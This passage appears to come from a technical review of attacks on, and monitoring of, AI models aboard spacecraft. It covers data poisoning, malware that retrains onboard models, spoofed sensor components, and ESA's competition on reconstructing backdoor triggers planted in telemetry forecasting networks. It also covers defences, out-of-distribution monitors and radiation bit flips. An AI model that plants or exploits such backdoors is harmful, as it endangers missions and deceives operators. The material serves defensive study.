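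Salkield and colleagues estimate that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000, but they didn't transmit anything or test the attack on a real dish. Salkield, Birnbach and colleagues (2023) caution that findings about cheap attacks on navigation receivers do not apply well to other satellite links. The Firefly experiment is therefore strong evidence that the processing software accepted false data, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could deliver that data.

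The Firefly attack changes satellite data on its way to the ground, where a program with fixed checks looks for fires. Weber and Franke cite it as an attack on AI by sensor spoofing, but it leaves the satellite's sensors alone, and a model on board would still receive the true readings. The attack could affect that model later if engineers retrained it on the false images. The team that adapted WorldFloods to D-Orbit's camera trained on four downloaded images, so one false image would have made up a quarter of the set.

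### Ground stations and command access

To send false commands, an attacker has to break into the ground systems or transmit to the satellite directly, and must also get past any authentication. Thummala and colleagues expect the risk of break-ins to grow as companies rent out ground stations to remote users. They also argue that an attacker who has command access has little reason to craft misleading inputs, because deleting or replacing the model is faster and more certain. For example, an attacker who wants the satellite to point the wrong way can command it to turn directly.

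Their own simulations illustrate how hard it is to find a case where attacking the model is the best option. They used the core Flight System, an open-source framework that NASA missions use in flight, and OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI in simulated flight software.

In one simulation, the target was a program that predicted part of a landing vehicle's change in velocity. It had learned from sensor data that Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket collected on a suborbital flight. The attack assumed that somebody had broken into the ground systems and could write to the spacecraft's storage. Malware then changed the learning rate and retrained the program. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error $J$:

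$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla J(\theta_t)$$

If $\eta$ is too large, each step overshoots. For a single parameter with $J=2\theta^2$, the best value is 0 and each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-4\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$ the factor is 0.6, so the error shrinks. At $\eta=0.9$ the factor is −2.6, and after ten steps the parameter is about 14,000 times as far from 0 as when it started.

The simulated program failed in the same way. Its mean squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001 and reached $8.8\times10^{25}$ at 0.9. Thummala and colleagues call this a poisoning attack, although the malware changed a training setting, not the data. The damage would also be easy to detect, because a squared error that large means typical errors of about nine trillion units, which even a crude limit check would reject. The program was fragile even without an attack, since its error was already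 about $3\times10^{22}$ at a learning rate of 0.05.

The other simulation used video of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. A crater-recognition classifier stood in for the rover's real landing software, and malware added noise to each frame before the classifier received it. The classifier marked craters with a confidence above 50 percent on clean frames but did not find them on the noisy ones. The paper shows example frames but gives no error rate. Because the noise was random, the experiment tested robustness to a noisy camera more than to carefully designed inputs. Thummala and colleagues note that an attacker could choose changes too small for operators to see, but they did not test such changes.

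Both attacks require malware on the spacecraft, and malware that can rewrite camera frames could probably interfere with the landing more directly. The best reason to attack the model instead is that the attack would be easier to hide. Investigators might blame a noisy picture on the camera, whereas a forged command to fire the engines would stand out in the logs.

### Suppliers and training data

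A supplier can place hardware or software on a satellite before launch without having command access. Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026), in *Silent Subversion*, tested this route of attack in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. They added a component that appeared harmless but sent false readings labelled as coming from the star tracker, the camera that determines a satellite's orientation from the stars. The flight software identified each sender only by the ID number and format of its messages, so it accepted the readings, as did the ground station. The component could also disable the real star tracker and take its place.

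An attacker who can falsify a satellite's attitude data doesn't need an evasion attack. If a neural network steers the satellite, it will calculate a sensible command for the false attitude and turn the satellite the wrong way. Neither adversarial tests of the network nor proofs of its local robustness would reveal a problem, because the network is responding correctly to the data it receives.

Poisoning suits people who can change data, labels or a model file but cannot run code on the spacecraft or send it commands. An annotator or a company that supplies a pretrained model might be in this position. Many teams now start from models that another organisation trained, and few could inspect all of that organisation's data.

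Weber and Franke, who work at the space company Telespazio Germany, tried to establish who would carry out such attacks. They considered eight sources of threats: professional hackers, state-sponsored actors, organised crime, terrorists, compromised insiders, competitors, human error and environmental factors. They then matched these with six uses of AI:

- planning a mission or its ground contacts
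- analysing and forecasting telemetry
- processing logs and reports
- assistants that suggest procedures or manoeuvres
- searching across different kinds of data
- classifying satellite images

The resulting table lists 16 risks in development, training and operation, with compromised insiders as a likely source of 11, more than any other group. Weber and Franke name only insiders as a likely source of poisoned mission data, because recruiting an employee is probably easier for an outsider than breaking in and altering the archive. They expect hackers and state-sponsored actors to target the large text collections used to train language models, since these come from outside the space agencies.

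The analysis is a useful checklist, but it rests on the authors' judgement, and they call it preliminary. It doesn't estimate how likely each attack is or how much damage it would do, so a project can't use it directly to decide which defence to pay for first. Most of the six uses it covers are on the ground, and the image-sorting model on Phi-Sat-1 is one of the few onboard examples.

### Hunting for backdoors in telemetry models

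Teams that receive a new version of a model need a way to check it for backdoors, even if they can't see the data it was trained on. ESA held the Trojan Horse Hunt, a public competition on this problem, from 29 May to 29 August 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

The organisers used 14 years of telemetry from an ESA mission, reduced to three channels with one value every ten minutes. They trained a neural network with 12.7 million parameters to take 400 past values per channel, or almost three days, and predict the next 400. ESA's operations centre is considering using the same type of network. The organisers then made 45 further versions from this clean network. For 44 of them, they repeatedly added a pattern 75 values long to about one thirtieth of the telemetry and continued the training, using a different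 pattern for each version.

The altered networks learned to repeat their pattern. If $X$ is the recent telemetry, $T$ the trigger, $f_c$ the clean network and $f_p$ the poisoned one, then

$$f_p(X)\approx f_c(X)\qquad\text{but}\qquad f_p(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T$$

The two networks make nearly the same forecasts when the trigger is absent, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the poisoning. The poisoned network predicts that the pattern will come back once the trigger appears in its input. If the pattern resembled the signs of a fault, these false forecasts could confuse the controllers or, in the worst case that Kotowski and colleagues describe, repeatedly send the spacecraft into safe mode.

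Entrants had the clean network, the clean data and the 45 other versions, and had to work out the 75 values of the trigger in each channel. They knew how long the triggers were and that the networks would copy them. The winner, who competed as AmbrosM, tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, at several positions in the telemetry, and kept the shape that caused the strongest and most similar response. A program then stretched, shifted and smoothed it to improve the match. For further refinement, AmbrosM used the fact that the true trigger reproduces itself. The change in the forecast that a guess $\delta$ causes is

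$$G(\delta)=f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)$$

For the true trigger $T$, $G(T)\approx T$. If a guess $\delta$ is already close to $T$, $G(\delta)$ is often closer, so the program can replace $\delta$ with $G(\delta)$ and repeat. This may not reach $T$ if the first guess is poor, so the program searched through simple shapes first.

The score measured how far each reconstruction $\hat y$ was from the true trigger $y$, as a share of the trigger's range:

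$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{\lvert y_i-\hat y_i\rvert}{\text{range}},\,1\right)$$

Each trigger has 225 values, 75 in each of three channels. The range includes zero. Lower scores are better. If a trigger has a range of 0.1 and every reconstructed value is off by 0.005, the score is 0.05. The final ranking used the average score over 30 of the 45 cases.

| Entry | Average score | Time for all 45 networks |
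|---|---|---|
| All values set to zero | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' baseline program | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place (ESA Sports) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place (AmbrosM) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

An empty answer scores 0.173 rather than close to 1, partly because many triggers affect only one of the three channels, so zero is correct for the other two. The baseline's error was 13 percent lower than the empty answer's, and the winner's was 74 percent lower. Only half of the 217 teams beat the empty answer. About a third beat the baseline, many by reusing the public notebook, and just 14 improved on that notebook.

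One trigger was a random, rapid oscillation, which the organisers included to test the methods on shapes that nobody would guess. AmbrosM and the third-placed team reconstructed it well, but the runner-up's program smoothed much of it away. The two successes are encouraging because a real attacker has no reason to choose a regular shape.

The remaining version contained no backdoor. All three leading teams correctly returned an empty trigger for it, although the second-placed team set the values to zero by hand after its program failed to converge. A single clean network isn't enough to estimate how often these methods would raise a false alarm. The competition also scored how well teams reconstructed triggers, but an operations team would first need to know whether a model contains a backdoor.

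The winning program took about 17 minutes per network, which is short enough to run before an update goes into service. But Kotowski and colleagues warn that such searches would scale poorly if the length of the trigger were unknown, the response came after a varying delay, or the network did something other than copy the pattern. Reconstructing a pattern also doesn't prove that someone planted it, because a network can learn to react to an unusual manoeuvre or a new series of commands in its training data. Specialists who know the spacecraft therefore have to judge whether the pattern is hostile.

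### Threat catalogues and attacks in practice

Engineers often begin a security review with a catalogue of known attack techniques. The Aerospace Corporation maintains one for spacecraft, the Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis matrix (SPARTA), and ESA has a similar one, SPACE-SHIELD. In early 2024, Weber and Franke found that the only AI-specific techniques SPARTA explicitly covered were sensor spoofing and the poisoning of training data, and that SPACE-SHIELD had none. Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA for treating poisoning mainly as a way to evade intrusion detection and for not distinguishing training on the ground from training in orbit.

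SPARTA has grown since then. According to ExecutiveGov, version 3.0 introduced "indicators of behavior", which The Aerospace Corporation describes as signs that a spacecraft is departing from its normal behaviour. New Space Economy reports that version 3.2, released on 11 March 2026, lists nine tactics and more than 85 techniques. These additions concern attacks on spacecraft in general and don't show that coverage of AI has improved, so a project should check the current entries in both catalogues.

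ESA has also released a *Catalogue of Security Risks for AI Applications in Space* (2025), which lists data poisoning and backdoors among the nine most common threats. It partly fills the gap, but *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* notes that only registered users from ESA member states can read it in full. Other readers can see only a graphical summary.

This literature contains no confirmed attack on an onboard model. Vanlyssel and colleagues state that no publicly confirmed incident in orbit has involved a component that faked telemetry. The closest precedent they cite is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, since few satellites carried onboard models until recently and such an attack could look like an ordinary fault. Without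 confirmed cases, estimates of the danger depend on simulations and laboratory tests, in most of which the attacker had generous access.

Andrew Du and colleagues developed attacks on an aerial-image detector and on a satellite's cloud detector in 2022, but Thummala and colleagues point out that nobody had tried them in a spacecraft's flight software. A useful next experiment would be to place a pattern on the ground, photograph it with a satellite whose operators had agreed to the test, and measure how often the onboard model failed.

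### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training protects against evasion by adding misleading inputs, with the correct labels, to the training set. If finding each misleading picture takes ten extra passes through the network, training requires about 11 times as much computing. That work happens on the ground, so the model runs no more slowly in orbit. However, adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it protects mainly against the kinds of change that the engineers included. A small onboard model may also have too little capacity to handle both ordinary and misleading pictures well. The method is a sensible choice for a ship detector that people have a motive to deceive, but it is harder to justify for a camera that photographs craters on the Moon.

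Checks across independent sensors can catch false readings that a model would accept. Suppose a rogue component reports that a satellite is holding still while it is turning at 0.1 degrees per second. After one minute, the reported attitude will differ by 6 degrees from the gyroscope estimate. If the difference grew at only 0.005 degrees per second, it could stay hidden within the gyroscopes' error for a long time. The sensors must also be independent in software. If one component can send messages in the name of both the star tracker and the gyroscopes, the readings will agree and both will be false. Vanlyssel and colleagues note that many small satellites have only one star tracker, and a second one adds mass and cost.

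For data on the ground, the equivalent is to compare what different stations received. This is easy for Terra and Aqua because 168 other stations already receive their signals, and an attacker would have to deceive several of them at once. A private company with only one station can't make this comparison. Salkield and colleagues suggest that it could instead measure the signal's timing or look for small peculiarities of the satellite's transmitter, although this requires more computing and better equipment.

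Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who changed it. Weber and Franke recommend that teams store a digital fingerprint of the data where the people who manage the data can't reach it, then check the data against the fingerprint before training. Storage costs almost nothing, since 32-byte fingerprints for 10,000 pictures take up 320 kilobytes. The expense is in staff time and in keeping the people who manage the data separate from those who manage the fingerprints. A fingerprint proves only that a picture hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, so it wouldn't reveal that a picture was already false when it arrived over an unprotected downlink.

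Software needs a similar record. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) recommends a software bill of materials, which lists every component with its supplier, version and dependencies. If a supplier later discovers that somebody tampered with a pretrained model, operators can use the list to find which satellites carry it, though the list would not have revealed the tampering earlier.

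When satellites train a shared model, the ground station can limit the damage from a poisoned update by taking the median of each parameter instead of the average, because one extreme value shifts the median less. However, the median may also discard a valid update from the only satellite that has seen unusual terrain.

Signing model files requires only a short calculation on board and careful protection of the secret key, but the search for triggers has to come before the signing. Signing every message inside the spacecraft, with a separate key for each component, would stop one component from posing as another. This would take much more computation, because sensors send readings many times a second. Ellis and colleagues point out that older spacecraft often lack the capacity to run security software alongside their normal work. Such a spacecraft could sign only the messages that affect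 attitude and power, where a false reading does the most damage.

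## Monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs and outputs

Attackers, faults and unfamiliar scenes can get past the tests and defences that engineers prepare before deployment, so a monitor has to detect them during operation. The model's own confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar data, though it would be convenient to use because most classifiers already produce it.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

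Many two-label classifiers compute a raw score $z$ and convert it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a simple logistic cloud filter uses $z=10\times(\text{brightness}-0.6)$ and was trained on pictures with brightness values between 0.4 and 0.8. For the brightest of them, $z=2$ and the filter is 88 percent confident that the picture is cloudy. A completely overexposed picture has a brightness of 1, so $z=4$ and the confidence rises to 98 percent. This is higher than for any training picture, even though a saturated image contains no information about clouds. The filter's confidence depends only on how far the brightness is from the dividing line at 0.6, not on whether any training examples were nearby.

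An input monitor compares each input with the training data, so it could flag the overexposed picture. An output monitor would not, because "cloudy" is an ordinary answer. When the input is familiar but the computer is faulty, only the output monitor could flag the problem. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a commercial computer board in a proton beam while it classified ten known pictures in random order. In one run of 100 classifications, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

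An input monitor would not have flagged these pictures as unusual, and the board's health indicators also looked normal. The program kept running, answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed no related error, and the power readings were in their usual range. A memory test had passed just before the run, but it covered only 0.5 percent of the memory. The wrong answers stopped when the experiment reloaded the accelerator on schedule. Without that reload, they might have continued much longer.

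| | Ordinary-looking output | Absurd output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Correct operation, or a mistake that neither monitor detects | Output monitor can detect it |
| Unfamiliar input | Input monitor can detect it | Either monitor can detect it |

### Scoring the input

An input monitor computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using in-distribution data held out from training. For example, if 10 of 10,000 held-out images cross the threshold, the false-alarm rate in flight will be about 0.1 percent, as long as the ordinary images in flight resemble the held-out ones.

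The cheapest score is the energy score, which uses the model's raw scores before their conversion into probabilities. For a classifier with $K$ labels and raw scores $f_1$ to $f_K$, it is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Familiar inputs usually give at least one large raw score, and therefore a low energy. Suppose a clear picture of a coastline gets raw scores of 8 for "clear" and 1 for "cloudy", while a frame of static gets 1 and −6. The two scores differ by 7 in both cases, so the confidence is 99.9 percent for both images. The energy is −8 for the coastline but −1 for the static, because the static produced only weak scores. The calculation takes a few exponentials and almost no memory. However, it misses unfamiliar inputs that produce large raw scores, such as the overexposed picture.

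The Mahalanobis distance compares the features inside the network with those of the training data. If $h$ is the list of features for the new input, $\mu$ their average in training, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, then

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Two features with a correlation of 0.9 tend to rise and fall together. If both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an input with the values 1 and 1 has a distance of about 1, while an input with the values 1 and −1 has a distance of about 4.5, even though each value is ordinary by itself. The method is therefore good at finding unusual combinations that a separate check on each feature would accept.

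With 256 features, the matrix has 65,536 entries. At four bytes each, they would fill the entire 256 kilobytes of memory on InnoCube's attitude board, and each input would require about 66,000 multiplications. With 50 features, the matrix needs only 10 kilobytes. The method also depends on which features the network extracts. A network that learned only to separate cloud from clear ground may discard the details that make a new scene unusual.

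Reconstruction error avoids this dependence by using a separate autoencoder, like the one in the Bologna study of reaction wheels. If $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of an input with $n$ values, the score is

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

An autoencoder's reconstruction error should be high for unusual pictures. However, the autoencoder may rebuild a plain black frame almost perfectly because the frame has so little detail, so a frame from a dead camera would have a lower error than a picture of a city. The method also requires a complete pass through another network and the memory to store that network.

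An ensemble consists of several models that engineers train separately for the same task. They tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. If model $m$ gives the probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $M$ models, the disagreement is

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}$$

When five cloud filters give 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, their disagreement, measured by standard deviation, is 0.014. If they give 0.99, 0.15, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.81 for an unfamiliar scene, the disagreement rises to 0.32. The models can still agree on a wrong answer, especially if they were trained on the same images. Five models also need five times the computing and memory of one. For a network as large as Church and Nikolian's pose estimator, five passes would take about 0.67 seconds at 32 watts.

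| Score | Extra computing per input | Extra memory | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | A few exponentials | Almost none | Unfamiliar inputs with large raw scores |
| Mahalanobis distance, 256 features | About 66,000 multiplications | 256 kilobytes | Differences that the network ignores |
| Reconstruction error | One pass through a second network | 8 megabytes for two million parameters | Unfamiliar inputs that are easy to rebuild |
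| Disagreement of five models | Four more passes | Four more models | Mistakes that all the models share |

The energy score takes so little computation that there is hardly a reason to leave it out. The Mahalanobis distance is a sensible addition for most small satellites, since the network has already computed the features it uses. An ensemble is hard to justify on these satellites unless its models are tiny.

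### Checking the output

A range check requires the output to stay between two limits, such as the smallest and largest torque that a reaction wheel can deliver. A failed calculation can produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is above or below a limit comes out false. Software that rejects a torque only if it is greater than the limit therefore accepts NaN, a well-known mistake that can be avoided by accepting a torque only if it is within the limits.

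A check on the rate of change compares each output with the one before. If $y_t$ is the latest output, $v$ the fastest possible real change, $\Delta t$ the time between outputs and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for noise, the check requires

$$\lvert y_t-y_{t-1}\rvert\le v\,\Delta t+\varepsilon$$

Suppose a spacecraft approaches a target at no more than 0.1 metres per second and estimates the distance once a second. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the software rejects any estimate that differs from the previous one by more than 0.3 metres. It would reject a jump from 10 metres to 14 metres, but it would not detect an error that grows by 0.05 metres a second. If the 10-metre estimate was wrong and the target really is 14 metres away, the software would reject the correct estimate.

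Physics can link a model's output to other measurements. Over short periods, when outside forces have little effect, a satellite and its wheels keep their total angular momentum. If the wheels' angular momentum changes by $\Delta h$, the rotation rate of a satellite with moment of inertia $I$ must change by

$$\Delta\omega=-\frac{\Delta h}{I}$$

For a small satellite with a moment of inertia of $I=0.05$ kg·m², a change of 0.001 N·m·s in a wheel's angular momentum turns the satellite at about 1.1 degrees per second in the opposite direction. If a vision model then estimates no rotation, either the model or the wheel measurement is wrong. This check can catch a plausible error that would pass the range check, but it requires good values for the satellite's physical properties.

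Engineers can also compare the outputs with those they saw in testing. In the proton-beam experiment, no class made up more than a fifth of the pictures. The chance of ten correct outputs in a row being the same is about one in 2.4 million, so a simple counter of repeated outputs could have raised an alarm within a quarter of a second. A cloud filter can't use such a strict rule, because it should output "cloudy" many times in a row over an overcast ocean. Detecting gradual shifts in the mix of outputs requires the slower drift tests.

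Memon and colleagues recommend checking the accelerator's computation from end to end, not just whether the program is running. One way to do this is to run a stored picture with a known answer after every 100 real pictures, which adds only 1 percent to the computing load. This would expose a stuck output whatever the scene below, but it gives less protection against a fault that changes the answer for only a few kinds of picture.

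### Single-event upsets in the model's weights

An energetic particle that passes through a memory chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If enough charge collects in one cell, the stored bit flips. This single-event upset does not damage the cell, and writing the correct value again fixes the error. Until then, the model uses a wrong number. According to Wang, radiation in orbit can cause crashes and silent data corruption, in which results are wrong but no error appears.

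*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a fault-tolerant processor for neural networks on satellites, gives a rate of around $5\times10^{-10}$ upsets per bit per day in low orbit. For one commercial memory chip in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the rate is $4.66\times10^{-9}$ when solar activity is low. Extreme solar events can raise the rate there to $10^{-2}$. Multiplying these rates by the size of a model shows how much the risk varies, if the memory has no error correction:

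| Model | Low orbit | Geostationary orbit, low solar activity | Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million 8-bit parameters | One flip in 250 days | One flip in 27 days | 80,000 flips a day |
| 840 million 32-bit parameters | 13 flips a day | 125 flips a day | 270 million flips a day |

The harm from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 mantissa bits that hold its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by about 0.00000006, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into $1.7\times10^{38}$. If the weight is instead stored as an 8-bit integer with a step of 0.01, flipping even the highest bit changes it by only 1.28. Quantising a model to fit on a small computer therefore also limits the damage from a single flip, although each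 remaining bit matters more.

To test how bit flips affect a model, engineers record its answers on a set of inputs, flip some bits in a copy of the weights, and run the same inputs again. They count the changed answers, restore the weights and repeat with other bits. In *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network that detects faults in an electrical power system. They flipped a chosen bit in 10 percent of the stored values in every layer and measured how many previously correct classifications became wrong.

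The damage began at around the 20th of the 32 bits, counting up from the lowest, and was greatest around the 25th, an exponent bit. Flips in most of the mantissa made no visible difference. The highest exponent bit was 0 in all the weights, and changing it to 1 caused most of the complete failures, because it could produce infinity or NaN. Ten percent corruption is far more than a satellite would normally experience, so the experiment shows which bits to protect but not how quickly accuracy would fall in orbit. It also shows that upsets can impair a monitor if it is a neural network.

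Flipping bits in software represents faults in main memory well, but Greco and colleagues caution that it is less realistic for faults in the processor's calculating and control circuits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) likewise notes that tests close to the hardware are more realistic but require access to its internal design. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulates an accelerator's circuits and disturbs individual storage elements, because a beam test alone may reveal too little about how a fault spreads.

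Beam tests show what real particles do to a complete chip. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) compared copies of a network's weight memory from before and after exposure to neutrons, and found 492 flipped bits. A bit flipped about every 46 seconds in the beam, but the network used only 3.9 percent of that memory, so a flip hit a weight in use only about once every 20 minutes.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports proton tests of a TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. Errors in the main memory stopped the tests, so they were visible, but errors in the processor's logic and on-chip memory mostly caused silent data corruption. Such undetected errors are a good reason to check outputs even on a computer with error-correcting main memory.

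The run of 39 "birds" may not have come from a flipped weight, since Memon and colleagues could not locate the fault. Of the nine abnormal events they recorded, seven stopped the program, which a simple timer can detect, and two produced wrong answers. They kept the answers from only 62 of the 92 runs they started, so they may have missed other silent errors.

Engineers commonly limit the build-up of bit flips by scrubbing, which means rewriting the weights from a clean copy at regular intervals. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, measured how much longer the interval between rewrites could be if software repaired some of the damage. They simulated particle strikes on 8-bit networks that predict numerical values. A third of the strikes flipped several neighbouring bits, and the average was 2.65 bits per strike.

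Their training method pushes each row of weights toward a combination of 32 smooth waves. During operation, the software fits these waves to the row and looks for a value that stands out sharply. If it finds one, it fits the waves again to the other values and uses the result as a replacement. The software doesn't need a second copy of the weights to do this.

| Protection | Longer interval before error rises by 5% | Longer interval before error rises by 50% |
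|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 2.04 times | 1.96 times |
| Standard error-correcting code | 1.62 times | 1.07 times |

The figures are medians over six data sets. The standard code corrects one flipped bit in each memory word and can detect two, so it works poorly when one strike flips several neighbouring bits. The repair method looks promising for cheap computers without error-correcting memory, but Ma and Bloom assumed that radiation would not affect the scaling factors that convert the 8-bit weights back to ordinary numbers. An upset in one scaling factor could change a whole row of weights. A checksum can detect a change in either the weights or the scaling factors, and a team can combine it with any of these methods.

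### How many alarms are real

A monitor with impressive test scores can still produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Take a camera that records one picture a second, or 86,400 a day, of which five are truly unfamiliar. A monitor that detects 95 percent of unfamiliar pictures finds 4.75 of them on average. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the 86,395 ordinary pictures, it raises about 86 false alarms. With $\pi$ for the share of unfamiliar pictures, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

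$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{4.75}{4.75+86.4}\approx0.05$$

About 95 percent of the alarms are false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 18,000 ordinary pictures for half the alarms to be real. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, engineers would need to test roughly 55,000 independent ordinary pictures without a false alarm. A stricter threshold would probably also miss more of the five unfamiliar pictures.

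Requiring two alarms in a row is a limited remedy for false alarms, because whatever causes one in one picture will probably cause another in the next. A satellite in low orbit moves over the ground at roughly 7 kilometres per second, so a bright salt flat stays in a 70-kilometre-wide picture for about ten seconds. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in succession would be one in a million, and the rule would leave only one false alarm in about 12 days.

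Suppose each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of repeating in the next picture. The 86 false alarms then form about nine episodes a day, averaging ten pictures each. Requiring two alarms in a row removes only the episodes that last one picture, which leaves about eight. Requiring five in a row still leaves nearly six. If the unfamiliar pictures appear one at a time, either rule also discards every real alarm.

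Grouping neighbouring alarms into episodes gives operators nine events to review instead of 86, but it doesn't make the monitor more accurate. Adding a second check that uses different information can. Suppose an output check flags 1 percent of the ordinary pictures and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If its errors are independent of the input monitor's, raising an alarm only when both flag a picture leaves 0.9 false alarms and 2.9 real ones a day, so about three quarters of the alarms are real. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because an odd but harmless picture can set off both checks. Requiring both to agree also misses more than two of the five unfamiliar pictures.

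### Spacecraft anomalies and unfamiliar data

Telemetry monitors have the same problem with rare events, and their alarms do not necessarily indicate faults. A healthy spacecraft can produce data unfamiliar to the model, for example during its first large orbital manoeuvre, while some faults produce familiar data, as when a stuck sensor repeats an ordinary temperature. OOD monitors detect unfamiliar data, whereas anomaly detectors are supposed to find faults. Many anomaly detectors use the same scores as OOD monitors, however, so they also flag the manoeuvre.

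*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anomalies from "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected changes such as resets, calibrations and commanded manoeuvres. Its public dataset contains 1.55 billion measurements from 176 channels on two missions, covering 17.5 years in total. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists marked 148 anomalies and 690 rare nominal events in the data. On Mission 2, 613 of the 644 marked events were nominal, so a perfect detector of unusual data would mostly report changes that the operators expected.

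The benchmark's main score counts events, not individual measurements. Precision $P$ is the share of detected events that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real events that the detector finds. The $F_{0.5}$ score combines them but gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

A detector that raised one continuous alarm for a year would overlap every event and could seem very precise. To prevent this, the benchmark lowers the precision of detectors that flag too much normal data, as *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) explains. The original tests counted rare nominal events as correct detections because none of the algorithms could tell them apart from anomalies:

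| Detector in the original tests | Data | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting network (Telemanom-ESA-Pruned) | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Same method | Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Windowed isolation forest, which looks for windows that are easy to separate from the rest | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
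| Same method | Mission 2, all channels | 0.034 | 0.746 | 0.042 |
| Threshold at five standard deviations | Mission 2, all channels | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

Methods that were almost free of false alarms on a few channels produced mostly false alarms on the full sets. The full sets also contain more events, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But Kotowski and colleagues found the same loss of precision when they trained the forecasting method on all of Mission 1's channels and tested it on the small set. Each added channel can raise a false alarm, and because the channels are linked, a false detection in one can spread to others. On Mission 2, a plain statistical threshold did better than the neural networks. None of the algorithms could accurately distinguish the nine anomalies in the test data from the many nominal events.

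Later work has improved the results, mainly on the easier versions of the task. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, used Mission 1's six-channel set to develop a detector small enough for a CubeSat. A neural network forecasts the telemetry, and the software raises an alarm when the measurements differ too much from the forecast. They then searched for a smaller network that would do the same job:

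| | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 72.3% | 61.6% |
| $F_{0.5}$ | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Working memory | 2,043 kilobytes | 59 kilobytes |
| Multiply-and-add operations | 56.7 million | 354,000 |

The reduced network needs 97 percent less memory, but it misses 38 percent of the events instead of 28 percent. The $F_{0.5}$ score makes this loss look small because it favours precision over recall. Goetze and colleagues argue that spacecraft operators prefer this balance, since false alarms create work for them and the spacecraft's own protection covers many missed faults. This preference is reasonable when people on the ground use the detector only for advice. If an onboard model has no other protection, recall should have more weight.

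*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry in ESA's public challenge, which used Mission 1 data. The program compares each stretch of telemetry with the shapes of known anomalies and combines the results across channels. It scored 0.931 on the part of the test data for which contestants could see their scores during the competition, and 0.853 on the hidden part. The version that combined three window lengths did best on the visible part, but one with two lengths did better on the hidden part, so the choice of three partly fitted the visible data. The scores are encouraging for faults that resemble earlier ones, but provide less evidence about new kinds of fault. The challenge again made no distinction between anomalies and rare nominal events.

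The full Mission 2 data remain difficult. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), the model with the best balance between detections and false alarms had a precision of 0.243, so about three quarters of its detections were false. One improvement would be to give the detector the command schedule. A temperature change just after a planned heater command is probably harmless, while the same change without a command may be a fault. The benchmark includes millions of command executions, but its anonymised names make it hard to match a command to the channels it affects.

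These results all concern telemetry, so they don't show how well the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance would work on images from orbit, where the scenes and possible faults are different.

### Hakuto-R and the correct measurement

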